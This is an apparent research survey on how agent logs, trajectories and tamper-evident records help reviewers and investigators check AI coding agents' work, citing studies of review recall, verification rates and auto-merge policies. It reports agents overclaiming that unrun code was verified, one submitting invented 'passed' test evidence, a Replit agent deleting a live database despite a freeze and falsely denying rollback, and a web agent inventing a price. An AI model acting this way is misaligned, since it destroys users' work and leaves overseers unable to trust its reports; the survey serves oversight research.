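*AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build software and compared their final reports with their trajectories. Six reports on newly built programs made claims that the trajectories contradicted. In four of them, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, when the code had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described the output of its finished program, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

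When several agents work on the same code, the order of events is not enough to show which patch a test result belongs to. *LoopSkill* (2026) warns about "stale or foreign evidence", such as a test result from an older patch or from another agent's patch with the same filename. Jarmak recommends tying each result to the version of the code, the version of the program that checked it and the environment in which it ran. For the invoice change, the test entry could include a fingerprint of the two files, which the reviewer would compare with the fingerprint of the files in the pull request.

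A model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the trajectory before it. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. But the detector needs the trajectory, so it can't help a reviewer who has only the report and the diff.

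### How often agents skip the last check

Khan and K S ran a prototype of Soei on 45 sessions with GitHub Copilot's agent, recorded between April and October 2026. The sessions contained 20,577 tool executions. The researchers divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one developer prompt to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 of them. They estimate that 23.4% of these 893 episodes ended without any check after the last edit (95% interval: 17.1% to 35.7%).

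The prototype had to recognise checks from tool names and command text, which proved difficult. Only 4.5% of the checks it found were formal tests. More often the agent ran the script it had just changed (40.3%), looked at the result in a browser (20.5%) or loaded the new code to see whether it would import (15.6%). The earliest version of the classifier missed many of these and labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified. Khan read a random sample of 30 of those episodes and found a check in ten.

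He and K S revised the rules three times. The final version labelled 25.1% of the episodes unverified, and Khan agreed with 25 of the 30 he sampled. He also agreed with 29 of 30 that it had labelled verified. They used these results to correct the estimate:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

Here 0.251 × 0.833 is the share of episodes that the classifier correctly labelled unverified, and 0.749 × 0.033 is the share it wrongly labelled verified. The 95% interval accounts only for the small size of those two samples, not for differences between developers, and there was only one developer.

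All 45 sessions came from Khan's own computer. In them he used a single agent product for his work at Intel, much of it on tools for testing manufactured chips. He also did the auditing. The paper calls the audits blind, but each sample contained episodes with only one label, so he presumably knew what the classifier had decided. Khan and K S also propose Soei as the remedy for the gap they measured. Nobody else can check the sessions because they are private and contain passwords. The researchers describe the result as a pilot, not an estimate for developers in general.

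The measure also has errors in both directions. If Khan tested a change by hand outside the agent, the episode still counts as unverified. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so an episode that ended with a failed test counts as verified. Applying the full rule would require the test results.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a quite different result from Khan's. In its experiment with four coding agents, Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps examined. They may not have run it after their last edit, and the experiment still confirmed 13 cases, across all four agents, in which an agent claimed too much. Still, the result suggests that agents test more consistently when a project has a test suite ready to run, which much of Khan's work may not have had.

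Khan and K S report a higher figure for the to-do lists that agents keep while they work. Of 322 items that the agent marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This figure can overstate how much work went untested, because if an agent marks five items complete and then tests them all together, all five count as unchecked. Even so, a reviewer should not assume that an item was tested because it is marked complete.

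Of 3,548 edits that the agent requested, 40 (1.1%) failed or had no recorded completion. A log that records an edit when the agent requests it would list all 40 as changes to the code. If the agent overlooks a failed edit, its pull request may describe a change that was never made.

A log should record the result of each action as well as the request for it, because an agent that overlooks a failure can go on to do damage. In a July 2025 case in the AI Incident Database, Google's Gemini CLI agent misinterpreted one failed command while handling a user's files. It kept going, and the errors that followed permanently destroyed his work.

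### What a passing test leaves open

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents reached patches that passed. The researchers used 1,136 successful runs by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with eight models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests. For each task, the researchers merged several successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution. They then scored every run on how much of the map it covered and how sensibly it moved between exploring, editing and verifying. They called the 122 runs (10.7%) that scored below a cutoff "Lucky Passes".

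Khan and K S cite the 10.7% as support for their own finding, but most Lucky Passes have little to do with missing checks:

| Type of Lucky Pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated, poorly directed attempts until one worked | 42 |
| A partial fix that passed because the tests were too weak | 41 |
| Short runs with no verification step | 19 |
| A valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

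The 19 runs with no verification are only 1.7% of the successful ones. This is compatible with the 23.4% from Khan's sessions because the two studies count different things. Sahoo and colleagues accept rereading an edited file as verification, and a run can avoid the no-verification category without checking anything after its last edit. The 10.7% also depends on where they set the cutoff, and the rate varied by model, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

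The 41 partial fixes should worry a reviewer more. The log of such a run could show a genuine test passing after the last edit even though the fix was incomplete. For the invoice change, a test that sends one invoice through a fast database would pass with either timeout. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared 300 accepted submissions by coding agents with 300 "silent misses", which were submissions that failed grading. Silent misses were no rarer when the agent's last test run had passed. A reviewer therefore needs to read the test as well as its result to know what it would have caught.

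### Who writes the record

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online programming tools company. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had frozen changes. It then reported that a rollback, which returns the project to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack found that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback that reverses database changes.

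Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports them as his claims. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database. The data was also recovered, which is strong evidence that the agent was wrong to say it couldn't be.

The agent told Lemkin afterwards that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing, but nothing in these reports supports that explanation. The database setup is more useful to an investigator. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit used one database for previews, testing and production at the time. An agent working on a draft of the app could therefore reach live data. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a separate development database.

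Lemkin needed to know what the agent had deleted and whether a backup existed. Both could be checked in the database and the backup system without relying on the agent. Test results should also come from a source other than the agent, because an agent that writes its own evidence can make it up. *Nidus* (2026) reports that, during development of the engineering system of that name, an agent submitted evidence marked "passed" for features it had never tested. The developers then had the server compute a fingerprint of the test files, and it now rejects evidence from an agent that hasn't run the tests. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) copies test failures directly from the testing tool into a database, so the model can't reword them.

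A record from outside the agent's software can also show actions that the agent's log leaves out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one such email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Zhao would check the firm's claim against that server and the mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through. If the invoice agent had sent test emails to real customers, the gateway's log would list them even if the agent's log did not.

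### What a hash chain protects

Someone could also alter a log afterwards. A hash chain makes this easier to detect by using fingerprints of text, like the content hash in an Agent Trace record. A function such as SHA-256 produces these fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Khan and K S compute the fingerprint of each event like this:

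hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of event number i, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint stored with the previous event, and ∥ means joining the two together. The chain grows in these steps:

1. Choose a fixed starting value, h₀.
2. Join h₀ to the first event and compute h₁.
3. Join h₁ to the second event and compute h₂.
4. Continue in the same way, storing each fingerprint beside its event.

Suppose event 3 is recorded as "mailing tests failed", and someone changes it to "mailing tests passed". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h₃ that doesn't match the stored one. If the person also replaced the stored h₃, the mismatch appears at h₄ instead, because the original h₄ depended on the old h₃. To hide the change, the person would have to recompute every fingerprint from event 3 onward.

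Khan and K S verified a chain of 42,398 events in about a third of a second on a laptop, and rebuilding a chain after altering an event would take about as long. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore recommends keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere that the log's owner can't rewrite. Without that copy, someone could also delete the last ten events and leave a shorter chain that still passes every check.

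A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. If the Nidus agent's invented "passed" had gone into one, it would have received a valid fingerprint. An event that nobody recorded leaves no break in the chain, because the next recorded event links to the last recorded one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

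A recorder outside the agent can narrow this gap. The one in *HANSARD* (2026) numbers every tool call, message between agents and request to the model, so an investigator who finds calls 16 and 18 knows that 17 is missing. This works only for channels that have a recorder, so it might miss an email sent by a program that the agent starts.

### Long histories and exposed passwords

A reviewer may also see an incomplete log because the viewing tool doesn't load all of it. Khan and K S consider tools that, when they restart, read only 24 hours of history or 2 MiB (about two million characters) of a transcript. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted longer than 24 hours. The paper's summary gives 48.1% as the share of the data beyond a 2 MiB limit, but in the detailed results that figure is the share in the six transcripts that exceeded the limit, including the parts within it. Based on the published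 sizes, a tool that loaded 2 MiB of each would miss about 32% of the data.

When part of the history is missing, the longest sessions lose the most. If the missing part contains the developer's instruction to leave the database settings alone, an edit to the database timeout looks permitted. If it contains the final test run, a verified change looks unverified. A viewing tool should show where the history it has loaded begins and ends, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an unloaded event for one that never happened.

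Keeping the full log can also expose secrets. In 16 of the 45 sessions, Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys, in 1,326 records. Only 44 of these were the developer's prompts. The rest were the agent's messages (654) and the inputs to its tools (628), because the agent repeated secrets and put them into commands. Many of the matches may be false alarms or repeats, and the 208 most reliable ones came from five distinct keys. But anyone who can open the full log can copy any working key in it, and one is enough to cause harm.

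Soei deals with this by discarding the content before it stores anything. Its log keeps the type of each event, its time, whether it succeeded and a scrambled form of the file path, but no prompts, messages, commands or output. A search of the log found no passwords, and the log took up only a fifth of the space. But a reviewer of the invoice change would learn only that a check had run after the last edit. The log would not include the query that timed out, the developer's request or any reason the agent had given for the new limit.

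Other designs keep the content but restrict who can read it. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts it by default, and the log's owner can then disclose individual events to an auditor. aiAuthZ erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the fingerprints, so the chain still passes its checks. After that, an investigator could prove that the log once held an entry for the 09:45 test and what outcome it recorded, but could not read the output to find out what the test had covered.

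## Whether reviewers find more problems when they can read the log

The most direct evidence on whether a log helps reviewers find problems they would otherwise miss comes from AI reviewers, which already do much of the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* compared pull requests written by agents and by people in the same repositories. Other agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that received any review, and people were the only reviewers for 8.08%.

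### A trial with AI reviewers

Luo and colleagues had coding agents carry out 113 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark built on 91 real repositories. Three models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each did every task once, producing 339 implementations, each with a trajectory.

To score a review, the researchers needed a list of the problems in each implementation. DeepSWE has a reference solution for every task, which the agents never see. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each agent's code with the reference solution and the task description, then wrote reference comments on the agent's code, 882 in total.

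GPT-5.6 Sol was also the reviewer, working in two review tools, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI. Three coding models and two tools make six combinations. In all of them, the reviewer could read the diff and explore the repository. The main measure was reference recall:

recall = reference comments the reviewer matched ÷ all reference comments

Two comments match if fixing the problem raised in one would also fix, or largely fix, the problem raised in the other. If an implementation has four reference comments and the reviewer raises one of them along with three other concerns, recall is 25%, whether or not the other three are valid. The researchers calculated recall for each of the six combinations across all the tasks, then averaged the results.

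Adding the full trajectory gave the small gain in mean recall mentioned earlier, from 23.03% to 25.87%, with improvements in four of the six combinations. But reviewers retrieved only about 10% of the trajectory's text, so they may never have opened the most useful passages. The researchers therefore tried four other ways of using the trajectory:

| What the reviewer had besides the code | Mean recall | Recall on problems that explain a failed task | Median cost per review (US dollars) |
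|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% | 22.90% | 0.36–0.56 |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Full trajectory, used to challenge a first review of the code | 27.08% | 32.49% | 0.71–1.06 |
| Full trajectory, with useful evidence picked out before the review | 27.83% | 31.65% | 0.60–0.91 |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% | 30.81% | 0.45–0.60 |
| Evidence-linked map | 30.35% | 40.40% | 1.13–2.06 |

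The third column covers 51 reference comments that directly explain why an implementation failed the benchmark's tests. GPT-6 Astra picked them out by comparing each comment with the test results. The cost column gives the range across the six combinations.

### From an assumption to a defect

The cattrs case mentioned earlier shows how a log can help a reviewer find a defect. The cattrs library can turn a dictionary containing the text "1" into an object, here of type `Inner`, whose field `x` is the number 1. Developers can change this conversion by registering a hook, a function that cattrs calls to build objects of a particular type. The task was to add partial conversion, which keeps a record's valid fields and reports errors for the invalid ones.

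Early in the run, GPT-5.5 wrote that the existing code was designed for all-or-nothing conversion, so it would build a separate path for partial conversion. It expected the new path to pass individual fields to the registered hooks, "which preserves custom hook behavior". The reviewing agent then registered its test hook, which always returned 999, for `Inner`. The existing conversion returned 999 for the text "1", which confirmed that the hook worked. The new conversion returned 1 for the same text.

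The new path had bypassed the hook. Without a hook, 1 is the correct answer, so a reviewer who tried the new feature on ordinary data would have seen nothing wrong. A company that used a hook to remove customers' names from records, for example, could have been left with names in its partly converted data and received no error message.

Luo and colleagues don't say whether the reviewer with only the diff also found this defect, so the log may not have been necessary to find it. A reviewer who knew cattrs well might have thought to test hooks without reading the log.

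### How the evidence-linked map works

Before anyone inspects the code, a coordinating agent turns the trajectory into the evidence-linked map, a short list of things to check. It takes the requirements from the request, then lists facts and questions from the run, each with a reference to the event it came from. It keeps what happened separate from how the agent interpreted it. The median map has eight questions.

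One example comes from FastAPI, a Python framework for building web services. The task was to add a setting for automatic replies to OPTIONS requests, which ask a server what it allows at a given address. FastAPI organises addresses into groups called routers, and one router can include another. The setting can be on, off or unspecified, and an unspecified inner setting should follow the outer one. During the run, a test of which setting took priority failed. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite passed. The map then included this entry, shown here in simplified form:

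| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Including a router copies its settings, and the agent had to correct the order of priority |
| Question | Does the right setting still take priority after repeated or nested copying? |
| Place in the code | `include_router` |
| Possible counterexample | One router included through two parents with opposite settings |
| Check | Try nested routers with two parents |

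The reviewer ran a simpler version of the check, leaving the setting unspecified at two inner levels and turning it on at the outermost one. The server should have replied to the OPTIONS request but returned an error. The code had changed "unspecified" to "off" when it made its first copy, then treated "off" as a deliberate choice at the next level. A reviewer who saw only the 11 passing tests would have had little reason to look there, but the earlier failure showed that the agent had already made a mistake with this logic.

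After making the map, the reviewer can run up to ten such checks, and a separate pass over the code looks for problems missing from the map. Reviews took longer with the map, with median times ranging from 3.22 to 7.12 minutes, compared with 1.85 to 2.42 minutes for the diff alone.

A review using only the messages took 1.88 to 2.90 minutes and cost little more than a review of the diff. The researchers repeated one combination three times. In those runs, the messages and the map both averaged 36.71%, compared with 27.14% for the diff alone. The map's overall lead over the messages is therefore uncertain, although its lead on the 51 failure comments is larger.

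### Whether the log caused the improvement

The reviewers who had only the diff never saw the task description, while the others could find it in the trajectory, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for rather than from seeing how the agent did the work. In the invoice example, a reviewer who knew that the developer had asked only about duplicate emails might question the new timeout without reading anything else in the log.

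The reference comments could increase this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had the task description when it wrote them, so some probably concern requirements that a reviewer with only the diff couldn't have known about.

Comparing the map with the messages avoids this problem, because both included the request. Recall on the failure comments was 9.6 percentage points higher with the map than with the messages. However, reviewers with the map did far more work, and their reviews cost about 2.5 to 4.5 times as much as reviews of the diff alone. For that price, a team could run several ordinary reviews and combine the results. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on finding bugs, reports that giving them more computing power was effective. A fair test of the map would give every reviewer the same budget.

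Extra work is a less likely explanation for the messages' six-point advantage over the diff, because the costs were similar. But the messages included the request, which could account for much of the advantage. The full trajectory also included the request and raised recall by only 2.83 points, so the request alone may not help much. Alternatively, reviewers may have overlooked the request in the full trajectory or been distracted by the rest of the log.

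Luo and colleagues point out that 98.58% of the maps' questions cite tool calls or their results. The reviewers therefore used the record of the run, but they may not have needed it. A reviewer could cite a test result in a question they would have asked after reading the request alone.

The researchers didn't measure precision, the share of a reviewer's comments that are valid, because a comment that matches no reference may still identify a real problem. Reviewers can raise recall by writing more comments, but that is unlikely to explain the results here. Across the six combinations, they wrote 1,945 comments with the diff alone, 1,890 with the messages and 1,994 with the map. Comments written with the map matched 574 references, compared with 428 for the diff alone. Still, a team that adopted the messages or the map wouldn't know how many of the unmatched comments were wrong.

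The reference comments may also be wrong. The researchers tested their method on 100 pull requests written by people, and it recovered an average of 81.22% of the 126 human review comments. But in that test the model compared the first version of each change with the version merged after review, which showed much of what the reviewers had asked for. A DeepSWE reference solution is not a revision of the agent's code, and some differences between the two may be reasonable design choices.

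The 51 failure comments are more reliable because failed tests support them, but there are so few that a gain of 17.5 points corresponds to only about nine comments.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed, fixed and traced back to the pull requests that introduced them. By July 2026, the best result was 71.9%. The models and code differed from those in Luo and colleagues' trial, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the low recall in that trial may be due as much to the reference list as to the reviewers.

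GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the references, reviewed the code and decided which comments matched. If it was too quick to count its own comments as matches, recall would be higher in every condition. The increase could be largest for reviewers who had seen the request, since they would tend to describe problems in the same terms as the references.

GPT-5.6 Sol's own code had the fewest reference comments (185, compared with 355 for GPT-5.5 and 342 for Gemini), which suggests that it was the strongest of the three coding models. The full trajectory did not help reviewers with this code. One tool's reviewer matched 28 comments with the trajectory and 30 without it, and the other's matched 30 with it and 31 without. These differences are too small to show that the log did harm. Perhaps a stronger model leaves fewer failed tests and doubtful assumptions in its log for a reviewer to follow up. Or perhaps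 GPT-5.6 Sol, as the reviewer, was less likely to flag a problem after reading its own reasoning. Repeating the reviews with a different model would help distinguish these explanations.

### Separating the request from the record of the work

A better experiment would give reviewers the same code changes under five conditions:

| Condition | Request | Record of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | No | None |
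| Code and request | Yes | None |
| Messages added | Yes | The agent's messages |
| Full log added | Yes | Messages, tool calls and results |
| Wrong log added | Yes | The log of another agent's attempt at the same task |

Comparing reviewers who see only the code with reviewers who also see the request would measure how much the request helps. Giving a third group the full log as well would measure how much the log adds. Another group would get the wrong log, taken from a different attempt at the same problem, to test whether reviewers benefit from knowing how this particular code came about or just from seeing someone else work on the problem. All the reviewers would need the same budget, and people would have to judge whether each review comment was valid.

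Reviewers on many teams already have some form of the request, such as a linked bug report. For those teams, the record of the work would probably add less than the 7.32-point gain from the map. If "code and request" did almost as well as "full log added", teams could improve reviews just by attaching the developer's prompts, and keep the full log for investigations.

### What people do with a label and a prompt

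These results may not apply to human reviewers. Zhong and colleagues found that AI reviewers concentrate on defects and code improvements, while people also comment on understanding, testing and sharing knowledge. People also read much more slowly, and a log that a model can read for a few cents could take a person an afternoon.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations during code review. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. In two of the files, a label attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, and gave a date and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, and the researchers had added faults to it. Each passage had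 a label for only some participants.

The researchers measured fixations, when the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between fixations. Participants spent longer fixating on labelled code. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 seconds for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for the shortest passages.

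The saccades were about the same length with and without a label. Longer saccades suggest that a reader is skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly, although many participants said they had. Saccade length is an indirect measure, though, and the paper cites earlier research in which people who fixated longer on buggy code found more bugs. The extra time may therefore have helped participants find faults. The study can't show whether it did, because the researchers didn't count the faults participants found and had told them their performance wouldn't be assessed.

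The label also combined a prompt, coloured highlighting and a claim about who wrote the code. Any of these could have made participants spend longer looking, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

In interviews, 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they agreed. Seven treated it as documentation, reading it first to learn what the code was for. The other two did both. One engineer who found a mismatch said they would ask the author, "did you actually intend to have this code". Another participant complained in the review that the prompt was unclear.

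Twelve participants also said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more looked mainly for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. A reviewer who trusts the agent might therefore check the invoice change for style and miss the timeout.

Khojah and colleagues recommend letting reviewers open the prompt, and the whole conversation if there was one, when they want it. A randomised trial at Meta also supports keeping extra material hidden until reviewers choose to open it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes the trial, which tested a tool that suggests a patch for each review comment. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches and let reviewers expand them. Reviewers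 have little time to spare, since they already go through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, according to an analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

### Explanations and over-reliance

A log could also make reviewers more likely to approve bad code. Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, about half of whom worked as developers, to accept or reject nine small changes to Python code. GPT-4o had reviewed each change and recommended a decision. Participants saw some recommendations alone, some with reasons, and some with reasons plus a detailed explanation attached to particular lines. They followed 66.67% of the recommendations shown alone, 89.22%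 of those with reasons and 77.45% of those with the detailed explanation, although they gave the detailed version the highest trust rating.

The drop from 89.22% to 77.45% could be due to chance, because only the difference between bare recommendations and those with reasons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A faulty shuffle also paired some sets of changes with some versions more often than intended. Each participant still saw one easy, one medium and one hard change in each version, but differences between particular changes could have affected the results.

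All of GPT-4o's recommendations matched the project's decisions, so participants who followed them made the "right" choice. Giving reasons therefore improved their decisions. But reasons might be just as persuasive when a recommendation is wrong, which this study didn't test. The detailed explanation could also mislead a careful reader. One participant noticed that it seemed to contradict GPT-4o's advice to reject a change, and accepted the change, which the project had rejected.

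*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged both correct and incorrect assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition which should always hold, such as "no customer has received the same invoice twice". Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and felt about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Reviewers who read the tests in an agent's log may therefore still not notice that a test checks the wrong thing.

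The closest evidence on reading logs comes from web tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a log of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made one up, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant who read the log believed it.

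The second study compared three summaries of the log: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text that cited its sources, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized that it was wrong 39.13% of the time with the flowchart, 52.17% with the text and 65.22% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Judging by their explanations, several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

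In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary log with a version that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the log. Participants were right 77.08% of the time with the linked version and 72.92% with the ordinary log, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. Participants found errors faster with the linked version, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.82 out of 7 instead of 3.64. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

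This checklist resembles the evidence-linked map, which also lists requirements and links its contents to events in the log. The important difference may be that the AI reviewers used the map's questions to run new checks on the code, whereas the checklist gave people green ticks for requirements the agent had met by its own account. In the invoice log, a tick beside "tests pass" might discourage a reviewer from asking what the tests covered, while the question "What happens if the query takes eight seconds?" would give the reviewer something to try.

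Even a good design may not get much attention in daily work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review. It also cites a study of four engineers whose engagement declined as a task went on.

### What nobody has tested on people

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how many defects people find in an agent's code changes with and without its log. It is therefore unknown whether a log helps human reviewers, whether a summary or a list of questions would help them more, and how often a false rationale would persuade them to approve a bad change. Every participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies had some form of log, so the studies can't show what people would have missed without one.

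Other studies test whether people understand a log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about what an agent had done on machine-learning tasks. They got 93% right with a new viewing tool and 80% with an existing one. In *AgentStepper* (2026), 12 students and doctoral candidates interpreted a coding agent's trajectory and looked for bugs in the programs that run such agents. A reader could do well on any of these tasks and still miss a defect in the code the agent wrote. The survey about Tracybot is even weaker evidence, because respondents only rated screenshots.

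*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that could provide much of the missing evidence. Developers will review agents' changes using the diff, either alone or with the prompt, a short rationale, or the full session record. The researchers plan to measure defects found, false positives, correct decisions to accept or reject, and review time. Comparing the results for the prompt and the full record would show how much it helps reviewers to see the agent's work as well as the request.

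The announcement doesn't mention including false rationales, which would be needed to measure over-reliance. For the invoice change, some reviewers could get a record of a production query that really had run past five seconds, while others got the same code with an invented claim that one had. If both groups approved the timeout equally often, the rationale would be persuading reviewers without helping them tell a good change from a bad one.

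## Approving changes to production code and investigating failures

A reviewer deciding whether to merge the invoice change may have only a few minutes, so they need a short record that helps with that decision. If the billing service fails in the spring, an investigator may have days or weeks to find out why, and will need a complete record because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

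### How much there is to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

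The company kept up with the growing number of pull requests partly through more human review but mostly by moving review to AI tools. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19% to about 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting as before. With so many more pull requests, the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

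He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A team reverts a change only after someone traces a problem to it. If the new timeout slows the billing service on the busiest day of each month, it could stay in the code for a long time without affecting the revert rate.

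The 11.8% increase in review rounds for AI-generated code, mentioned earlier, comes from Zhong and colleagues. They counted exchanges within a conversation about one block of code, and only for code that somebody commented on, so the figure leaves out code approved without comment. A study of one company by He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The two results may be compatible because the studies counted different kinds of rounds.

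Review rates also depend on who is running the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no traceable use of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI use, so agents can't be the only reason for the low rate.

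*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests people had produced with AI in open-source projects received no outside review or comment. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Yet these contributors are presumably the least likely to know what else a change, such as a new timeout, affects.

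*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, reports a survey of 239 practitioners about when an AI-authored change deserves a reviewer's time. Respondents generally didn't reject such changes outright, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, a contributor who answers questions, and someone to maintain the code after it is merged. The paper uses "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on the reviewer when the reason, the testing or the owner is missing. For example, a reviewer without the invoice session would have to work out the reason for the timeout edit from the code, while the developer who ran the session could look it up fairly quickly. The survey answers concern scenarios in a questionnaire, so they don't show how much time reviewers actually lose.

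### Which changes need a person

Some companies now sort changes by risk and let software approve the safest ones. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel did this. Vercel hosts websites and sells the agent that does the reviewing, so it has an interest in the result. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. Previously, a person had to approve every one, but over half of the approvals came without a comment.

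Now a model reads the diff, title and description of each pull request and rates its risk as high or low. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure count as high-risk and need a person's approval. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off count as low-risk. Whatever the rating, two fixed rules require a person to approve any change that touches 100 or more files or any file with a designated owner.

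The model has to copy lines from the diff and write a rationale before it gives its rating, so every automatic approval comes with a short record. If it finds no evidence of risk in the code, it rates the change as low-risk. This could be a weakness for changes like the timeout. The invoice edit is in the billing code, so the payments rule should send it to a person. But in a service with a harmless name, changing a 5 to a 30 wouldn't look dangerous, because the danger is in other code that shares the database connection and isn't in the diff.

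Vercel reports that engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This difference is weak evidence, because even if review had no effect on reverts, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The model rated 92% of security changes as high-risk, so about one in twelve could have merged without human review unless a fixed rule caught it.

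Human reviewers can miss problems in the changes sent to them. Only one change during the experiment caused an incident and a rollback. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The model had rated it high-risk, and a human reviewer approved it.

Meta runs a much larger system, which has merged over 331,000 changes (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). A machine-learning model ranks each change by how likely it is to cause an incident, and the cutoff depends on where the change came from. By default, changes written by people qualify only if they rank among the safest 5%. Changes from some automated tasks with good records can qualify if they rank among the safest 50%. An automated task must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and had few of its changes reverted or rejected.

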